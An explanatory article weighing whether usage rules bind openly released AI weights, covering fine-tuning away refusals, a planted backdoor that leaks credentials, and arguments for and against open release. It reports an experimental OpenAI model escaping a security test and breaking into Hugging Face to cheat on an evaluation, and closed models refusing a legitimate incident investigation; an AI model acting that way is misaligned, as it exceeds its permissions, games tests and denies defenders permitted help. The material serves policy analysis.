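# Whether usage rules can be enforced once AI model weights are openly released

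## Open weights and the limits a developer can set

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers often publish usage rules with the weights and train the model beforehand to decline certain requests. Developers, security researchers and governments disagree about whether anyone can enforce these limits once other people have copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce limits more easily because it can read requests, block some of them and close accounts.

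### Weights, training and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and the largest open-weight models have trillions of them. During training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

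Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. Developers use the same family of methods to shape a model's behavior. In refusal training, they reward the model for declining harmful requests until it does so fairly reliably. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a person who can train those weights further can weaken it, often for little money.

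A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. To turn it into a product, a company adds other software, such as a chat window, filters and a connection to the web. A scaffold is software that gives a model goals, memory, tools and permissions, and an agent is a model that uses such tools to pursue a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, might read a project's files, run a test, edit the code if the test fails, and try again. The scaffold and the model can come from different companies. Amazon built its open-weight model Ergo to work inside coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The operator is whoever runs the model and decides its instructions, tools and permissions.

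### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to AI models. Some developers keep a model entirely within the company. Others offer it through an app or an interface that customers' software can send requests to. A few also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. All of these models count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which means their developers have released the weights. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, and has no restrictions on use.

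People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Llama, for example, had a restrictive licence and came without its training code. The distinction matters a lot to researchers who want to know how a model was made, but less for enforcement, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the training data or training code.

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In early November it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores agents on real users' tasks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面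 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models on the cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*). Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both trail the best closed models by some months on most measures.

Amazon released Ergo, the main American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and in Amazon's own software engineering test it ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro and below the newest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published open weights.

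Some open-weight models are too large for practically any single consumer machine. IT之家 puts the Kimi K3.1 Pro files at about 5.6 terabytes in their usual precision and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Many people will therefore use such models through a company, not necessarily the developer, that runs a copy for them. When Moonshot announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, Krywko (2026) noted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations would then be able to host and modify the model. Smaller open-weight models, however, run on a personal device.

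### Four kinds of limit

Written rules are the most familiar limit. A licence sets out how people may copy and change a model, and an acceptable use policy lists what they may and may not do with it. Amazon's licence for Ergo allows users to run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they follow its acceptable use policy.

Some usage rules serve commercial purposes rather than preventing harm. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but added a paragraph that, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Kimi K3.1 Pro has Moonshot's own licence, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions, both commercial. A company that sells the model as a service and bills more than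 $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Whether a court would enforce such terms is a separate legal question.

A developer can also build limits into the weights, chiefly through refusal training. A related method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model knows less about it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the hard security problems in the company's own test, a modest drop from 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

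A developer that hosts its model can also run controls around it. Filters screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Staff monitor use, investigate suspicious accounts and ban them, and the company can update the model or its filters for everybody at once. For example, Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, studied 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity that it had banned over the year to March 2026. These controls are not part of the weights, so people who download the weights do not get them. A developer may package a filter with an open release, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that users can trivially disable such safeguards. The institute still thinks they are worth having, both to guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and as components that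 honest companies can build into their products.

The last kind of limit comes from the scaffold. An operator can instruct an agent to stay off certain websites, withhold the password to a payment system, or require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. Withholding a tool is a firmer limit than an instruction because it does not depend on how the model responds.

| Kind of limit | Who can change it before release, while only the developer runs the model | Who can change it on a downloaded copy |
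|---|---|---|
| Written rules (licence, acceptable use policy) | The developer, which can also close the account of a user who breaks them | The developer still owns the text, but the holder chooses whether to follow it, unless a court or another company steps in |
| Refusals and gaps in knowledge in the weights | The developer, through further training | Any holder, through fine-tuning or direct editing; the developer can change only its own later versions |
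| Controls around a hosted model (filters, monitoring, bans, updates) | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, who may install them, alter them or do without |
| Instructions and permissions in the scaffold | The developer, and customers who build on its model within its terms | The operator of the copy |

Microsoft and NVIDIA reach a similar view in joint guidance for businesses. Once an organisation holds the weights, they write, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). The word "universally" matters because many holders are firms with reputations and customers to protect. Microsoft and NVIDIA urge these firms to replace the missing safeguards with their own input filters, output checks, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. They also stress that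 a system's risk depends on how it is used and on the safeguards around the model, not on openness alone.

According to the same guidance, a holder can unintentionally weaken a model's built-in protections by fine-tuning it, merging it with another or compressing it, even if its performance on ordinary tasks stays intact. Someone else may also have altered the copy before the holder received it. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. In OpenAI's coding tool, the altered model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to confirm by cryptographic signature that a file matches the one the developer published, and only then test how the model behaves.

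### One request by two routes

A developer has many chances to intervene while it hosts the model, as a case from May 2026 shows. A user asked Claude to help prepare a grant application for research that aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such research can help in developing vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The details are in Singh's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

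Anthropic could act before, during and after the request. It restricts access to Claude by region, but here an intermediary platform got round this by connecting through infrastructure in the United States. A classifier (an automatic filter, in this case for dangerous biology) then blocked the request. If the classifier had missed it, the model's refusal training might have stopped it, and a hosted model can also have a filter on its answers. Afterwards, Anthropic traced the intermediary and found a link to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. Across the five biological cases in its report, it shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate, and used them to improve its safeguards. Its newer models restrict a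 wider range of biological questions, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* notes.

Even so, these controls have gaps. The platform's operator returned under new identities, and the platform automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to other companies' models with looser safeguards. In another of the five cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, but the researcher continued with weaker ones. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm.

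Suppose the person with the chikungunya application runs a copy of an open-weight model on their own hardware. They need no account, so the developer cannot check their region or ban them. No filter screens the request unless they have installed one. If the copy is unaltered, refusal training may still make the model decline, which may be enough to stop a casual user. A determined user can fine-tune the refusals away or find a derivative (a model made from the original) in which someone else has already done so. The developer receives no record of the exchange, so it has nothing to investigate or learn from, and it cannot tighten the safeguards on that copy.

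If the holder rents a copy from a hosting company, most of the missing controls become possible again, but the host controls them and may choose not to use them all. Amazon offers Ergo for download and also runs it on its own cloud service. It promises its cloud customers that it will not store their prompts or the model's answers, so an investigator would have no old conversations to read.

When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the only measures that could still affect a request are those the developer took before the download: choosing the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, wording the licence, and deciding to publish at all.

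### No recall

A developer that regrets a release can ask sites such as Hugging Face, where most open-weight models are available, to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal does little to stop motivated ones, who can use a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Hedlin, who wants the United States to publish more open-weight models, acknowledges that they have no "kill switch".

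The UK AI Security Institute agrees that a developer cannot roll back an open release, but adds that halting downloads can slow the spread. It also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that people stop using the harmful one sooner. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fix and hope that holders install it, whereas the host of a closed model can apply one for all its users at once.

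## The argument that rules bind only those who choose to keep them

Once a developer has published its weights, it can no longer compel anyone to follow its rules. Several researchers conclude that compliance is then voluntary. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with "holder" meaning any person or body that has a copy of the weights:

1. Every holder can change or ignore each limit the developer set.
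2. The developer cannot see how holders use their copies and cannot take the copies back.
3. Some holders will want to do what the limits forbid.
4. The limits therefore bind only those holders who choose to keep them.
5. One developer's restraint achieves little if another developer releases an equally capable model.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the developer cannot make users comply. Premise 3 is needed to show that this is a problem, because a rule needs no enforcement if nobody wants to break it.

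### The case for each premise

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the technical side in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards inside any model, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and experiments are needed to measure how difficult it is. To illustrate that openly released weights cannot be recalled, they compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

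The premise about what holders want comes partly from philosophy. In a 2021 Aeon essay, Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe imagined a technology that made it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. They argued that people differ so much that some fraction would always choose to use it, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism or something else. They called this fraction the "apocalyptic residual".

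Less extreme examples are easy to find. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk in late 2025, Casper pointed to some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to have no safeguards. He also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which has found that offenders prefer open models for making images of child sexual abuse because they can work offline, with little chance of detection.

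Other people have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The 7,000 models are therefore good evidence that people want fewer refusals, but they don't reliably show how many of those people want to do harm.

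The release of gpt-oss also bears on premise 5. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's test also has a weakness. If a developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, each release by anyone makes the next one easier to justify.

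OpenAI was unusually careful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

Even a developer who is not reckless can make a dangerous release. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied groups of altruistic agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. They showed that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that ought to stay closed, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes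 it.

Still, premise 5 holds only when the other developer's model is equal. The lead of the best closed models gives some time, but the UK AI Security Institute put that lead at only a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

### Three versions of the conclusion

People who accept most of these premises draw conclusions of very different strength:

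- **The narrow version:** the developer cannot enforce its rules on copies that other people hold.
- **The broad version:** nobody can enforce them at a tolerable cost.
- **The catastrophic version:** the barrier between an open-weight model and a catastrophe, or a loss of control, is therefore only a convention, which lasts as long as every holder respects it. Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

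The narrow version of this argument has wide support. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who studies the risks of AI in biology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that developers can no longer enforce safety controls after release. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos of New York University likens an open-weight model to a helper that the user takes home and calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

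Casper and colleagues do not go that far. They think some safeguards can make misuse harder, and they list 16 research problems whose solution would help. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that no current method offers a firm guarantee, but that several can meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. Its researchers rate filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access to its weights as the two most important methods. A developer can do both before release, so neither conflicts with the narrow version of the argument. The two groups are not independent, however, as four of Casper's co-authors list the institute as an affiliation.

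Few people defend the broad version outright. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on biological risk, comes close in tone when it warns that there is "no recourse once the weights are out". But it also proposes four classes of action by the US government, most of them only if officials conclude that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also accepts the main premises. Yet in July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, which presupposes that governments can enforce at least some rules. He does use the broad version of the argument against one proposal, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He argues that the ban would do nothing to stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

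Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has similar doubts but draws a different policy conclusion. He told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not prevent malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and he questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. The broad version of the argument does not settle whether a developer should publish. If nobody can control released weights, a developer has a reason to withhold them, but also a reason to doubt that withholding them will help once others have released theirs.

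Andrew Dickson comes closest to the catastrophic version of this argument in a LessWrong post that criticises forecasts of AI's near future for leaving out open models. One such forecast, AI 2027, describes the best models of early 2028 as capable of going rogue. Dickson replies that if open models lag by a year, the public will have equally capable models by early 2029, presumably many of them without guardrails.

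The blogger Scott Alexander accepts part of this in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that nobody can permanently align open-weight AI against misuse or loss of control, because it is outside central control. He is still neutral on open release because he expects governments to act before most kinds of misuse become catastrophic.

### Why one violator can be enough

Suppose 100,000 people hold a copy of a model, and each independently keeps a certain rule with probability 0.9999. Even with compliance this high, about ten of them will break the rule (100,000 × 0.0001). The chance that nobody does is 0.9999 raised to the power of 100,000, or about one in 22,000.

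More generally, if each of *n* holders has a small probability *p* of breaking the rule, the chance that nobody breaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). The chance therefore depends mainly on *np*, the expected number of violators. For even odds that all 100,000 holders comply, each would have to keep the rule with a probability of about 0.999993.

How much it matters that some people will break the rules depends on how the harm grows with the number of violators. Some harms need only one violator, such as a pandemic caused by the release of a pathogen. Others, such as fraud, spam or abusive images, grow roughly in proportion to the number of violators. Suppose a campaign for responsible use halves the expected number of violators from ten to five. If the violation is fraud, the campaign prevents about half of it. If the violation is releasing a pathogen that causes a pandemic,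 the chance of at least one release falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Lowering that chance to 50% would require cutting the expected number of violators from ten to about 0.7.

The argument is therefore decisive for one-violator harms, if violators really can cause them. It is much weaker for proportional harms, because a rule that most people follow prevents most of the harm. Proportional harms can still be terrible for each victim. Many cyberattacks fall in between, since one attack usually has a limited number of victims but could spread much further.

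Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same mathematics over time. He assumes that each of *E* entities independently has an annual probability *P* of triggering a technology that ends civilisation, and that the first trigger is final. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

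For a rough value of *E*, he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, and found about 180,000. His later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), gives a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague. But such a plague might also require a lot of money for staff and equipment. If only 2,755 entities could manage it, the median would be 251 years. Nobody has measured *P*, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how much survival time depends on the number of people who could create such a plague.

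The argument also assumes that any holder of the weights can cause the harm, not just the one with the best AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a mathematical study of competition in AI, models both cases. If every competitor might independently cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is the product of their individual chances. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is the average of their chances, weighted by how likely each is to win. For five competitors who are each 90% safe, the chance of avoiding disaster is 59% in the first case and 90% in the second. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so the catastrophic version of the argument requires the first case to apply, with a model some months behind the frontier still dangerous enough to cause a disaster.

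### Independence, skill and motive

The figure of 0.00005 relies on people deciding independently, which is unrealistic. Holders use the same model and tools, read the same guides and live under a limited number of legal systems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is useless for the forbidden purpose, in which case nobody breaks the rule, and a 10% chance that it is useful, in which case each holder breaks the rule with probability 0.001. The average number of violators is still ten, but there is now a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about a hundred.

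Differences between people, by contrast, lower the chance of full compliance. If ten holders are certain to break the rule and the rest never would, the average chance of breaking it is the same, but the chance that everyone complies is zero. Sotos similarly argues that one capable entity determined to end civilisation is enough to end it, however well the others behave.

One person's violation can also make the next one easier, because others can download a version whose refusals someone has already removed. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss. A rule against removing safeguards therefore faces the one-violator problem even if the resulting harm is proportional.

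Breaking a rule does not by itself cause a catastrophe, however. Guerra explains in her interview with RAND that getting information out of a model is one small step towards a biological attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. If one violator in a thousand had the will and ability to overcome these barriers, ten violators would mean about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

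Even this calculation may understate the risk, because violators are not a random sample of ordinary users. Someone planning an attack has a special reason to seek out an unrestricted model. A better approach is to estimate directly how many people want to cause mass harm and could do so with the model's help. Sotos does something like this in defining *E*, which includes only those who can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver it. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but he puts *E* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

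Few people seem to have had both the will and the skill to carry out a deadly biological attack. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander notes that the median death toll of the non-state bioterrorism incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motive when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but it used the wrong bacterial strain.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* argues that Aum's failure offers less comfort now, because the cult lacked expertise, which AI models increasingly supply. In Anthropic's own trials, the Claude Opus 4 model improved people's performance on tasks relevant to acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53. The paper acknowledges that strong test results have not yet translated cleanly into guidance for a whole weapons project. Guerra, too, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI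 bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". The historical record is evidence about motive, which AI may not change much, but weaker evidence about skill, because almost all of it predates such help.

### What would refute each version

The narrow version of the argument would be false if developers could publish weights with safeguards that skilled people could not remove without spending more than they are willing to. It would also be false if developers could regularly find people who break their rules and make them stop, for example through the courts. A safeguard that stops only unskilled users would refute Cappos's claim of "effectively meaningless", but not the narrow version.

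Refuting the broad version requires showing that someone other than the developer, such as a hosting company, a government or a firm that makes DNA to order, can prevent most of the relevant violations with tolerable drawbacks. The standard depends on the kind of harm. Stopping half of all fraud would be a success, whereas a defence against pandemics must stop nearly every capable attempt. That defence does not need to control the model, because an attacker who cannot get the materials cannot carry out the attack, whatever the model has explained. Whether the drawbacks are tolerable is partly a value judgement, since two people might agree on how well a measure works and still disagree about whether it is worth the loss of privacy or useful research.

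The catastrophic version does not follow from the other two. Even if nobody can enforce any rule on the use of a model, a catastrophe may still require skills, materials or time that the model does not provide. The barrier is a mere convention only if the model's limits were the only remaining obstacle. Researchers could test this by giving people with little training an unrestricted model and seeing whether they can complete the hard practical steps with harmless substitutes. Repeated failure would count against the catastrophic version for that model, though perhaps not for its successors. Guerra warns that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on partial snapshots.

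Alexander doubts the catastrophic version for a different reason. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that governments will respond to the first small attacks by banning open-weight models. This would fail if attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts one in between, which he considers possible but less likely. His argument also requires the ban to work on models that people have already downloaded, or at least to prevent the release of more dangerous ones.

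For loss of control, the catastrophic version of the argument would be wrong if AI systems remained correctable even when careless people ran them, or if other people could reliably contain any that did not. The usual control methods do little to show this, because they assume an operator who wants to use them. Alexander thinks it is unsafe to wait for a warning, because a superintelligent AI would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. He takes some comfort in closed models' lead of about six months over open ones. If the closed models are aligned, they could use that time to warn people and prepare a defence. But he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so that defence is not yet reliable.

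## The argument that open release is still the better course

Many people accept that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but still want them to publish. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, took this position in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because having only a few closed models would concentrate control of critical technology. The letter followed the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories,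 according to Microsoft's page for it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, set out much of the argument before the letter, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The Brazilian policy adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes added a claim about where people go when they lose access, in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). All of them think the alternative to open release is worse, so showing that open release is dangerous doesn't refute them.

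### Closed models leak and fail too

Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can make such a device impossible to misuse. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model and offer them a narrow service instead. But then anyone with the full model has a large advantage over everyone else, so ambitious people will try to get it. Some will use bribery, blackmail or theft, and weights are easy to copy. Others will train their own, which Howard thought in 2023 would cost about $100 million. Thieves and rich organisations could then have unrestricted models while most defenders have only the restricted service.

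People also get around the safeguards of closed models without stealing anything. Some use jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, and acknowledges that the worst ones unblock a wide range of harmful outputs. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of its closed GPT-3.5 Turbo model.

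These points show that closed models are unsafe to some degree, but not that open release is better. The developer of a closed model can still block jailbreaks it finds, and it can screen fine-tuning requests or stop offering fine-tuning. Theft is more serious because it can't be undone. Still, a thief who wants an advantage has a reason to keep the weights private, whereas publication gives them to everyone. The letter's signatories have a stronger argument when they say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, since outsiders can examine an open-weight model themselves.

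### Power, and use that nobody sees

Howard sees the main danger of keeping models closed as political. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the people who control the full models could become more powerful than any state. He expects their advantage to grow by itself, because better models help their owners build better models. Licensing would increase it further by making newcomers ask permission to compete. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change also calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

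Gomes considers the same problem from the perspective of countries with few AI chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large clusters of these processors. A country without them cannot train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it to its own language and laws.

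Customers who depend on a closed model can lose access to it, as happened in June 2026. A US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically apply such a rule to a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reported. A customer with downloaded weights would have kept a working model. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that similar capability was widely available elsewhere. The Next Web points out that the letter's supporters make the same argument, that restricting one capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules while others find a substitute.

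Open weights spread the use of AI much more than its production, though. Gomes accepts that a country that runs somebody else's model cheaply has not gained the ability to train one. Such a country also depends on foreign developers choosing to publish the next version. The models that worry Howard most are the best ones, which the leading companies keep closed. Open-weight models are some months behind those, so they reduce the imbalance but don't remove it.

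Gomes adds his own argument that restriction displaces risk. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and providers in countries with weaker rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff in their organisations used forbidden public AI tools.

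This is good evidence that people evade chip bans and workplace bans, but weak evidence about model weights, because neither example involves a restriction on publishing them. Displacement is also an awkward argument for open release, since a model on a private computer is already about as hard to observe as any use of AI can be. Gomes's claim is strongest against a restriction that offers nothing in exchange. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity in view, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. He prefers wide release combined with checks built into the chips.

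### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known evidence that defenders need their own models comes from the AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in, but staff still had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

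Hugging Face first gave the log to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own infrastructure, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

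At the time, Hugging Face did not know that the intruder came from OpenAI. OpenAI later explained that its models had been looking for secret information to help them cheat in a test of their hacking ability. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, presents the episode as the reverse of some developers' claim that open models are the danger and guarded closed models are the defence. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

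Hugging Face's own disclosure is more cautious. It states that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. The company needed a model that would not refuse, and it also needed to keep sensitive data in-house. A closed developer could meet the first need by registering trusted defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Registration does not meet the second need if the model still runs on the developer's servers.

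GLM-5.2 was willing to help attackers as well as defenders. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test. The Hugging Face case shows that an open-weight model can be very useful to a defender under pressure. It does not show how many attackers find the same model useful, and the argument for open release depends on both.

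### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. In symbols:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a model gives dangerous instructions that are just as easy to find in a library, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though the harm may be terrible. Supporters of open release often argue in terms of marginal risk. The letter's signatories, for example, want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

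A controlled trial can partly measure what a model adds to the information already on the internet. Anthropic has given participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The difference between the groups' results is often called uplift. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift.

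Marginal risk depends on how many groups attempt an attack as well as on uplift, the amount a model improves each group's chance of success. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt some attack and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.02 a year. If a model multiplies each group's chance by 2.5, the number rises to 0.05, so the release adds 0.03. If the release also leads another 20 groups to try, the number rises to 0.1 and the release adds 0.08. A trial with recruited participants cannot detect this increase in attempts. It could also exaggerate uplift, because a better plan may not proportionally improve a group's chance of carrying it out.

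How much risk an open release adds also depends heavily on the baseline. A strong open-weight model may add a great deal compared with the internet alone, less compared with a closed model that people can jailbreak, and almost nothing compared with an equally strong open-weight model. The last comparison is reasonable for a single developer deciding whether to publish, but a poor guide for a government setting a rule for all developers. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the chance has risen by ten points.

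If someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months, publishing now mostly brings the danger forward by four months. The size of the gap between open and closed models therefore matters to both sides.

### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this gap was four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI took an open-weight model, found the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

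The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to ones that usually need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

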